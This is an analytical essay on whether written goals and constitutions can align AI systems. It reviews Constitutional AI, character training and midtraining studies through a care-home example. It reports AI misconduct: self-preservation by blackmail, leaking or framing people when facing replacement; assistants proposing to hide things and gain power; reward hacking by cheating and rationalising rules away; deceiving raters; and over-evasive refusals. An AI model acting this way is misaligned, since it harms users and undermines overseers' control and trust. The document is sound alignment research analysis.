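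The argument assumes that a system's goal is a separable part of it whose description has a definite length, and that training chooses among all the goals that fit the data as if at random, with shorter goals more likely to be chosen. Joe Carlsmith questions most of this in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language, so a difference of eight bits could easily disappear or reverse in another language.

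Carlsmith finds it more natural to count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A goal that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work, so training might favour it. But the difference is tiny. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits would be enough to give each one its own label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept would take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the one that needs the fewest. In a network with a trillion parameters, that is one parameter in every 20 billion.

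How far this weakens Hubinger's argument depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so because spare parameters improve performance, saving eight should make almost no difference. But Carlsmith mentions evidence that randomly chosen parameters are more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones. If training amounts to sampling from those functions, eight bits could still mean odds of 256 to 1, however large the network is.

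Carlsmith doubts that a system trained to collect gold coins would end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. That could happen if the lottery depended only on simplicity and hydrogen happened to be the easiest thing to point to. But training changes a network in small steps, and he thinks it more plausible that the system would end up with a goal related to what it was trained on, such as getting gold things.

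This makes arbitrary goals less likely, but it doesn't remove the rival in the table. When people grade a system's work in the care home, both the residents' condition and the graders' approval matter throughout training, so either could become the goal. As with the inspectors, only corrected labels can provide evidence against the rival. Suppose later blood tests show that the graders were wrong in some cases, and that the intended goal makes each corrected label nine times as likely as the rival does. Three such cases would outweigh odds of 256 to 1, because 9³ = 729. But the system might still learn to aim at what graders approve after a blood test.

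### Four ways to make a sentence into a goal

Developers don't have to wait for training to settle on a goal by itself. They can try to connect the manager's words to the system's behaviour in at least four ways:

| Method | Role of the words | What turns them into action |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | The system reads them before it plans | A language model writes the plans |
| Judge | They form a question about each plan | A program carries out the plan with the best verdict |
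| Training signal | They are the standard for scoring behaviour | Training adjusts the network towards higher scores |
| Raised value | They help developers find a concept inside the system | The system prefers plans that activate the concept |

The language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe keep their goals, beliefs and plans in files written in ordinary language. Their main examples are the characters in Smallville, a simulated town Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a written backstory with goals. A program records what the character observes, and a language model scores the memories by importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the next day. In the care home, the manager's sentence would be in the goals file, where she could read and change it.

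Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think stating a goal in words avoids two common failures of training. One is rewarding the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a system to put a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick over instead. The other is learning the wrong goal from the right reward. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the top right corner, a system learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. A written goal can include the word "cheese", which doesn't mean "top right corner" however often the two go together. Carlsmith had put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10 per cent if human-level general AI arrives, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should reduce such estimates roughly tenfold.

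That seems too large a reduction, because the language model that reads the file is itself a product of training. In one of their own examples, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, also explained how to steal without getting caught. Putting "be harmless" in a file wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. The model also rates the importance of memories. If it rates a resident's sedative as unimportant, the next day's plan may ignore it, even though the file of goals still contains exactly what the manager wrote.

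A reader of their essay pointed out that people plan using desires stored in their brains as well as any they have written down, whereas a language agent has only the written ones. The reader wondered how much of a person's real desires text can capture. The language model can fill in what the text leaves out, but then much of the goal is in the network, where the manager can't read or edit it.

In Barnett's proposal, one part of a system suggests plans and a language model rates them. The model doesn't need goals of its own, because a simple program can carry out whichever plan the model rates highest. The ratings therefore affect what happens even if the model would never act on them itself.

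The program pursues high ratings, so a planner that searches widely enough will probably find plans that the judge overrates, as in the sedative example. If developers have trained the planner to get high ratings, it may also learn to describe sedation as "a restful afternoon". The judge sees only the planner's description, so it could approve the plan even if it understood well-being as well as any nurse.

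Developers can use a goal stated in words to decide which behaviour training should reward, for instance by having a model score answers against a list of principles. Training changes the network itself, so the system no longer needs to look up the goal each time. This could make the goal harder to ignore than one it reads from a file, but it also makes mistakes harder to find and correct.

This method brings back the gap between behaviour and motive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a robot arm trained on human ratings to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters. A written principle against deceiving the raters would have helped only if whoever applied it could see what the arm was doing. Even accurate rewards leave some ambiguity. In another experiment, a system in a simple game learned to collect apples and to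 pick up shields against monsters, and it kept collecting shields when no monsters were left. A care home system could similarly come to value full record sheets for their own sake, because keeping them had always helped the residents.

Steven Byrnes proposes to change a system's motives more directly, by raising the value it assigns to certain thoughts, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He has in mind a future system in which one part produces thoughts and another assigns each a value, as he believes happens in the brain. The system carries out plans whose value is high. Current language models don't have this design, and Byrnes says his plan is probably irrelevant to systems very different from the one he imagines.

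His analogy is a person whose hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The person's brain now attaches a high value to the concept "moon". Since the value of a thought depends roughly on the values of its parts, the person also starts to like moon posters and the idea of becoming an astronaut, and hates the idea of a villain blowing up the moon. Nobody had to list these consequences. Byrnes would do the same to an AI with the concept "human flourishing":

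1. Let the system learn about the world, including human language, until it has the concept.
2. Find the internal activity that represents the concept, for example by recording what becomes active when somebody in a video says "human flourishing".
3. Give that activity a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.
4. Let the system plan, preferring thoughts that activate the concept.

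This method doesn't depend on rewards to produce the right motive, so in principle it avoids Hubinger's lottery. But it depends on finding the right activity, and step 2 could easily go wrong. The activity might represent a person *saying* "human flourishing", whether in person or in a video. A system that valued this would have reason to fill the world with people repeating the phrase. Byrnes accepts the objection. Before changing the activity's value, he would study when it occurs and what it is connected to. He adds that the system must regard the real world as real and videos as only videos, which might require some training in a robot body.

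Some targets would be harder to find. Byrnes considers the concept "I am being corrigible and helpful". To identify it, developers would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, but its behaviour could look the same if it were only pretending. Human flourishing is easier because the system can observe it in others. Byrnes also rejects more philosophical targets, such as what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, because he has no idea what that would look like in practice and so can't see how a system could recognise it.

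Even if the system starts out valuing the right concept, it may not continue to. A practical system has to attach some value to useful habits, such as recharging its battery, and might later decide that it cares about those for their own sake. The things it associates with "human flourishing" may also stop occurring together in new conditions. The system must also understand the concept well by the time it becomes able and willing to resist a change to its goals. Byrnes isn't very worried that the system might deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it.

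Byrnes doesn't know whether the result would be good, but he thinks it has a reasonable chance of being much better than the present world. Soares, as Byrnes understands him, is at least 90 per cent confident that developers won't get anywhere close to an intended goal. They therefore disagree about whether a rough connection between a concept and a system's motives would help much. In the care home it might help a lot, since a system that cares about the residents in a slightly wrong way would still bring them water.

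Developers could catch some errors by combining these methods. For example, the manager could keep her instruction in a file and use a separately trained judge to check the plans. But if the judge learned from the same graders as the model it checks, both may miss the same errors.

### The dispute since 2023

A year after his original post, Barnett regretted some careless wording but hadn't changed his mind, and he restated his case in terms of what models do. He wrote that people who worried about AI around 2015 commonly expected a system to follow its stated goal to the letter, with disastrous results. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This is a stronger point against Yudkowsky than the claim that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad, because it is evidence about whether models adopt the goals they understand, at least in familiar cases.

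Reviewers disagreed about what the post had achieved. One argued that people in 2007 had thought it impossible to get even approximate human values out of a machine safely, because only a superintelligence could supply them and it would kill everyone first. This reviewer said that language models had since proved that view wrong, and that too few people admitted they had changed their minds. Another thought the post extremely important but said the discussion had essentially failed to make progress.

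By 2026, each side had conceded part of the other's case. On the worried side, *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* accepts much of what Barnett wanted MIRI to acknowledge about models' understanding. Dearnaley, who is optimistic about using words to point models at goals, accepts Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding a goal and adopting it, but not his pessimism.

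They still disagree about how far the good behaviour of current models will carry over to more capable ones. Optimists can point out that written principles would hardly work if models hadn't already learned a detailed concept of goodness from text. A common reply is that today's models behave well mainly because they learned to imitate people, and that this influence will weaken as developers train them more heavily for results. The care home's system would be a test of this if its developers kept training it to improve the monthly figures. If the worriers are right, it could still explain perfectly what the manager means by "well" while acting on that meaning less and less.

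## What training on written principles has shown

The closest thing to a direct test of all five premises is a model trained to follow principles written in ordinary language. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 and called it *Constitutional AI*. If such a model does what its developers intended in situations that neither the principles nor the training examples covered, the written principles have conveyed that intent at least in those situations.

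### How a sentence becomes a training signal

*Constitutional AI* (2026), an introductory article from TDWI, describes the original method in two phases. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle, and writes a better one. Developers then train the model on the improved answers. In the second phase, a model compares pairs of answers, and its verdicts replace human ratings.

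Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, break the second phase into five steps. In the care home, they might look like this:

1. Developers collect prompts, such as a question about a resident who keeps getting up at night.
2. A model writes two answers to each. Answer A suggests finding out what wakes her, and answer B suggests a sedative.
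3. A *feedback model* reads the prompt, both answers and a principle, such as "Which answer would do more to keep the resident well?" The developers record the probability it gives to each answer.
4. They train a *preference model* to give answers scores that reproduce these verdicts.
5. They use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

Suppose the feedback model gives answer A a probability of 0.8. Preference models usually treat the chance that A beats B as 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are their scores. The preference model should therefore score A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

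The principle appears only in the third step. The assistant never has to read it, because the assistant receives only the feedback model's interpretation of the words, converted into scores. The assistant will learn any mistake that interpretation makes about sedatives, and even if the interpretation is right, it may still learn to aim at whatever scores well.

### One principle or many

Kundu and colleagues wanted to know how much text the third step needs. They wrote four principles against each of five traits: a model's stated desires for power, survival, self-replication and its own identity, and its tendency to take risks. They then wrote a second set of principles, phrasing in various ways the question of which answer was best for humanity, and applied it to 97,706 new prompts. They compared the resulting preference models by testing each on choices between harmless and risky answers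 to about 1,000 questions for each of nine related traits.

On some traits, the model trained on the general principle did nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. It did worst on identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time. The general-principle model also recognised ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained partly on human ratings of harmlessness, although nobody had trained it for that task. But the general principle worked on the nine traits only in the largest of the five models tested, with 175 billion parameters. One would expect this if the model has to supply most of a short text's meaning.

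The researchers then trained assistants and asked them, among other things, what they would do if others might take away something essential to their survival. An assistant trained on Anthropic's earlier list of principles suggested hiding the thing and building up power. One trained on the general principle and on human ratings of helpfulness replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone to survive. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful and nearly equally harmless.

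The general principle was less general than it sounds. Several of its nine sentences were about whether an AI put its own interests first or threatened humanity, which came close to naming the traits that the researchers measured. The feedback model was also given worked examples of the task. The assistants trained on the general principle answered "No" to nearly every question about whether they would express a given opinion, including opinions on immigration as well as power. Some of their apparent lack of ambition may therefore have been a tendency to avoid expressing any preference.

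A third assistant, trained without any ratings of helpfulness, became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. It started referring people to human experts instead of answering, which is safe but not obviously best for humanity. Kundu and colleagues treat this as over-training. This case shows how a model can drift from a principle while being trained to raise scores based on that principle.

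They also warn that the model has to interpret a general principle, and that its interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this bias may be hard to detect before people use the system. More specific principles gave the developers better control over particular harms.

### From a list of principles to a character

Anthropic and other companies now use written descriptions to shape a model's whole manner and outlook, which they call *character training*. The companies have published few details, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version, described in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements. One constitution, "flourishing", developed Kundu's principle about the good of humanity. Others described a loving, a sarcastic and a malicious assistant.

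For each character, a larger model given the constitution answered prompts, and a small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. They then had the small model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on both.

To measure the effect, they repeatedly let the models choose which of two traits from a list of about 150 to display, and had another model identify the choice. The "flourishing" and "loving" constitutions both suppressed traits such as arrogance, but the "flourishing" one produced a model more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter, while the "loving" one produced a gentler and more contemplative model. This is evidence for the selection premise, since the models learned different things from two similar descriptions. The training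 also made three models from different companies more alike. With the "loving" constitution, the average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

The characters were fairly robust. When the researchers inserted an answer from the original model into a conversation and asked for more, the trained models usually returned to character. But the researchers had revised the constitutions after testing early versions, so the first wording didn't always work. The same model taught the characters and judged which traits the trained models displayed, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge may be circular. It is also hard to predict from traits such as "supportive" what a model would do for human flourishing in a hard case. The caring, casual and protective versions of Llama all declined to say where to buy steroids, though in different tones.

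Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies much more on explanation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that it moves away from simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, towards teaching Claude why it should act in certain ways. The constitution still forbids some actions, but otherwise Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment as an experienced professional would, including in situations that no rule anticipated. In summary, Anthropic wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world".

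Claude helps turn the document into training data. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Constitutional AI Alignment*, it writes relevant conversations and suitable responses, and ranks possible responses. If one model misreads the document, the error could therefore enter the next model's training at several points.

### Rules, examples and reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether reasons help a model extend its principles. They wrote two documents that recommended the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on texts discussing the first document and another copy on texts discussing the second. Then they trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed these cheese preferences.

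The first model then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples fit both values, and the written reasons determined which one each model learned. This is probably the clearest evidence that words can point a model to one of several meanings that fit the same behaviour.

The same method helped with a more serious problem. In the test, an AI that manages email at a fictional company discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm, such as leaking secrets. Training on documents and then on examples of good conversation reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another, far more than either kind of training did alone.

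Li and colleagues also compared three documents with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another added detailed subrules, and the third explained the reasons and was as long as the second. They counted how often the models' reasoning twisted a rule to justify a harmful action:

| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

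Subrules helped, but reasons helped more. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on LessWrong, a reader worried that a model already trained to identify as a particular assistant might treat the documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and merely act that way. One of the researchers replied that they normally introduce the documents before that training. In the company tests, however, they introduced them afterward, so those results don't rule out the reader's explanation.

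Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

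The second set of examples differed in more than its reasons. The researchers produced it by telling a model to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the training may have taught caution as well as ethical reasoning. Another result is stronger evidence that reasoning matters. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times larger, even though the AI in these conversations never faced a temptation itself. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

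These results give the care home manager a reason to explain her instructions. If she writes only "avoid sedatives at night", the system may treat a new drug that makes residents dizzy as permitted. If she adds that drowsy residents fall, it can infer that the new drug is dangerous too. Extra examples may be less useful. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, adding examples to a written definition hardly helped another model recover the intended criterion, and carefully chosen examples did no better than arbitrary ones. But the examples in that experiment were in a prompt, and examples have much more effect when developers train on them.

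### When the rewards contradict the text

In most of these experiments, later training either supported the written principles or had little to do with them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied later training that opposed the principles. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on constitutions that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded the model for breaking those rules, in one experiment by answering harmful requests in a particular disguise, and in another by cheating on programming tasks.

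The constitution delayed the harmful answers but didn't prevent them. Halfway through training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the disguised requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned to give harmful answers just as slowly, so the delay didn't come from the words of that rule. Models with a constitution also learned to cheat on the programming tasks. Also rewarding them for following the constitution slowed the harmful answers further but didn't reduce the cheating.

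In 92 per cent of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, the preceding reasoning argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was only small, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. The reward had changed what the models did, and they now interpreted their principles to fit that behaviour. In the care home, a system rewarded for quiet nights might similarly keep its rule against unnecessary sedation but come to classify every sedative as "help with sleeping". A failure of adoption would then look like a failure of extension. A manager who responded by defining "sedation" more carefully would be treating the wrong problem.

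Khursheed and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a constitution gave reasons for its rules. This need not contradict the findings of Li and colleagues, whose models had to extend their training to situations where nothing rewarded bad behaviour. Khursheed's models had to resist such a reward. The reasons in Khursheed's constitutions were also peculiar. One constitution justified the rule against harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A better reason might have more effect, though Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

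Some lessons did survive. The models with a constitution still cheated less on short written tasks that differed from the programming tasks, and training on the disguised requests barely increased their lying. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with the constitution.

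*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose good actions and another on documents about AIs that chose bad ones, then trained both to reason. The two models answered differently on questions resembling the documents, but on average they behaved no differently when carrying out tasks as agents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better. The documents were mostly stories and reports about AI behaviour, not explanations of a set of principles, and the researchers deliberately did no safety training afterwards. Li and colleagues had also found documents inadequate without examples.

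### Where the words leave the choice open

Even a model that sincerely tried to follow its principles would need them to settle what it should do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations where principles fail to do this. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and generated more than 300,000 requests in which the two conflicted. They gave the requests to twelve leading models of the time, and in over 70,000 cases most of the models differed substantially in their responses.

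Five OpenAI models provide a better test of the wording than models from different companies, because all five were supposed to follow the same document, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's equivalent of a constitution. Three other models judged whether their responses complied. All five failed together in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of cases, but in around 5 to 10 per cent of the cases where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. For example, one principle required models to assume that users have good intentions, and others required them to withhold dangerous information, so when a researcher asked for something risky, both helping and refusing could count as violations.

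The judges also disagreed about what the words meant. On average, two judges reached the same verdict about 72 per cent of the time. Judges who flagged responses at random, at the same overall rate, would agree about 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures the share of the possible improvement over chance that a group achieves, was (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a science course without evolution or climate change. One judge approved the result because it contained nothing false, and another objected that leaving out established science was itself inaccurate.

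Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to cause conflict, so these figures don't show how often principles fail in ordinary use. They also didn't ask people to judge the same responses, and people might have disagreed as much as the models did. But the result matters for constitutional training, where a model like these judges provides the training signal, so the choice of judge partly determines what a principle means when judges interpret it differently.

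A constitution may have most influence on contested matters. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for acting in the patient's interest were already high and hardly changed, while scores for respecting autonomy and for justice changed most. Almost any sensible constitution might therefore get an AI system in a care home to treat an infection, but whether the system lets a resident refuse a bath may depend on the wording.

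The same behaviour can also fit different principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an attempt to recover principles from people's choices between responses. One language model produced a list about showing understanding and attending to relationships, and another produced one about inviting people to elaborate and giving practical advice. The two lists predicted further choices about equally well, at 65.7 and 66.0 per cent. So a model may behave as one principle requires while following another.

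Training a model to describe its own principles more accurately could help distinguish these cases. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that rewarding agreement between a model's stated principles and its behaviour increased that agreement, even for kinds of request and principles left out of training. But a model can reach agreement by changing either its stated principles or its behaviour. A system that sedates residents for convenience could become consistent by stating that it values convenience, which would be useful to know but wouldn't help the residents. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude, which gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

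Dearnaley argues in *Constitutional AI Alignment* that a constitution refers to a body of human ideas full of contradictions, which suggests that clearer drafting can't remove all the ambiguity. His example is Claude's moral status, which Anthropic connects to the philosophical problem of why there is conscious experience at all. Dearnaley objects that this problem is irrelevant in evolutionary accounts of morality, and that a capable model will detect the conflict and have to choose, much as a supreme court does. He wants constitutions to cover all the relevant fields and specify how to reconcile them. But the evolutionary account he prefers is also disputed, so a constitution that adopted it would just take a different side in the same disagreement.

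### Whether any text could be enough

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that better writing cannot solve the problem. He accepts that constitutions and similar methods are useful, but denies that they can produce alignment that survives greater capability, new situations and more independence. His argument has three premises:

1. Facts about what people choose or approve of don't determine what ought to happen.
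2. Human values are plural, and some, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure by which to rank them.
3. Any fixed statement of values will fit badly with the new situations that AI itself creates.

He adds that solving any one of these problems depends on solving the others. Learning values from data requires people's values to converge, which contradicts the second premise. Weighing plural values requires a justification for the weights, and the first premise implies that no data can supply one. Both solutions would also need the concepts to stay fixed.

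The first premise is true but not enough to support Spizzirri's conclusion. The manager supplies the judgment that residents *ought* to be well, so nobody has to derive it from the data. The system only has to find out what she means, which is a question of fact. Spizzirri is right that the same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim or a wish to conform, but the cheese experiment shows that an explanation can sometimes resolve this ambiguity.

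The second premise explains why principles conflict, as they did in Zhang's study. An instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what to do when helping would cause harm. But a nurse also has to choose between a resident's safety and the resident's freedom without a common measure for the two, and we still think nurses can be told what their job is. The premise shows that a text can't replace judgment, and Anthropic doesn't expect its constitution to do so.

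The third premise is harder to answer. Spizzirri imagines developers who train a system to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. The system later learns to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its conclusions. "Transparency" could now mean either clarity or faithfulness, and the original text doesn't distinguish them. He expects further training on human ratings to fail because the raters can't tell the difference. But he states the distinction in words himself, so a revised text could include it. He replies that each revision will also become outdated. Laws become outdated too, and people manage by amending them. Amending works only while people can notice the problem and change the system, and the transparency example is worrying because they might not notice.

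The claim that each solution requires the others also assumes that the solutions must be complete. People needn't agree about everything for a system to learn that dehydration is bad, and the concept of dehydration is unlikely to change much. Spizzirri could answer that partial solutions won't be safe enough for very capable systems. That may be right, but it depends on how much error is safe in such systems, and it doesn't follow from his three premises.

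Spizzirri also doubts that constitutional training can ever teach a model what its principles mean. He thinks the model learns which answers count as compliant, so it imitates people who follow values but doesn't respond to the reasons behind those values. Li's models did respond to reasons in one measurable way. They took a stated reason for preferring certain cheeses and applied it to art and politics. The care home's developers could test whether their system acts on a principle or on its graders' approval. They could explain that sedatives are dangerous because drowsy residents fall, train the system with graders who overlook one unfamiliar sedative, and then see whether it avoids that drug anyway.
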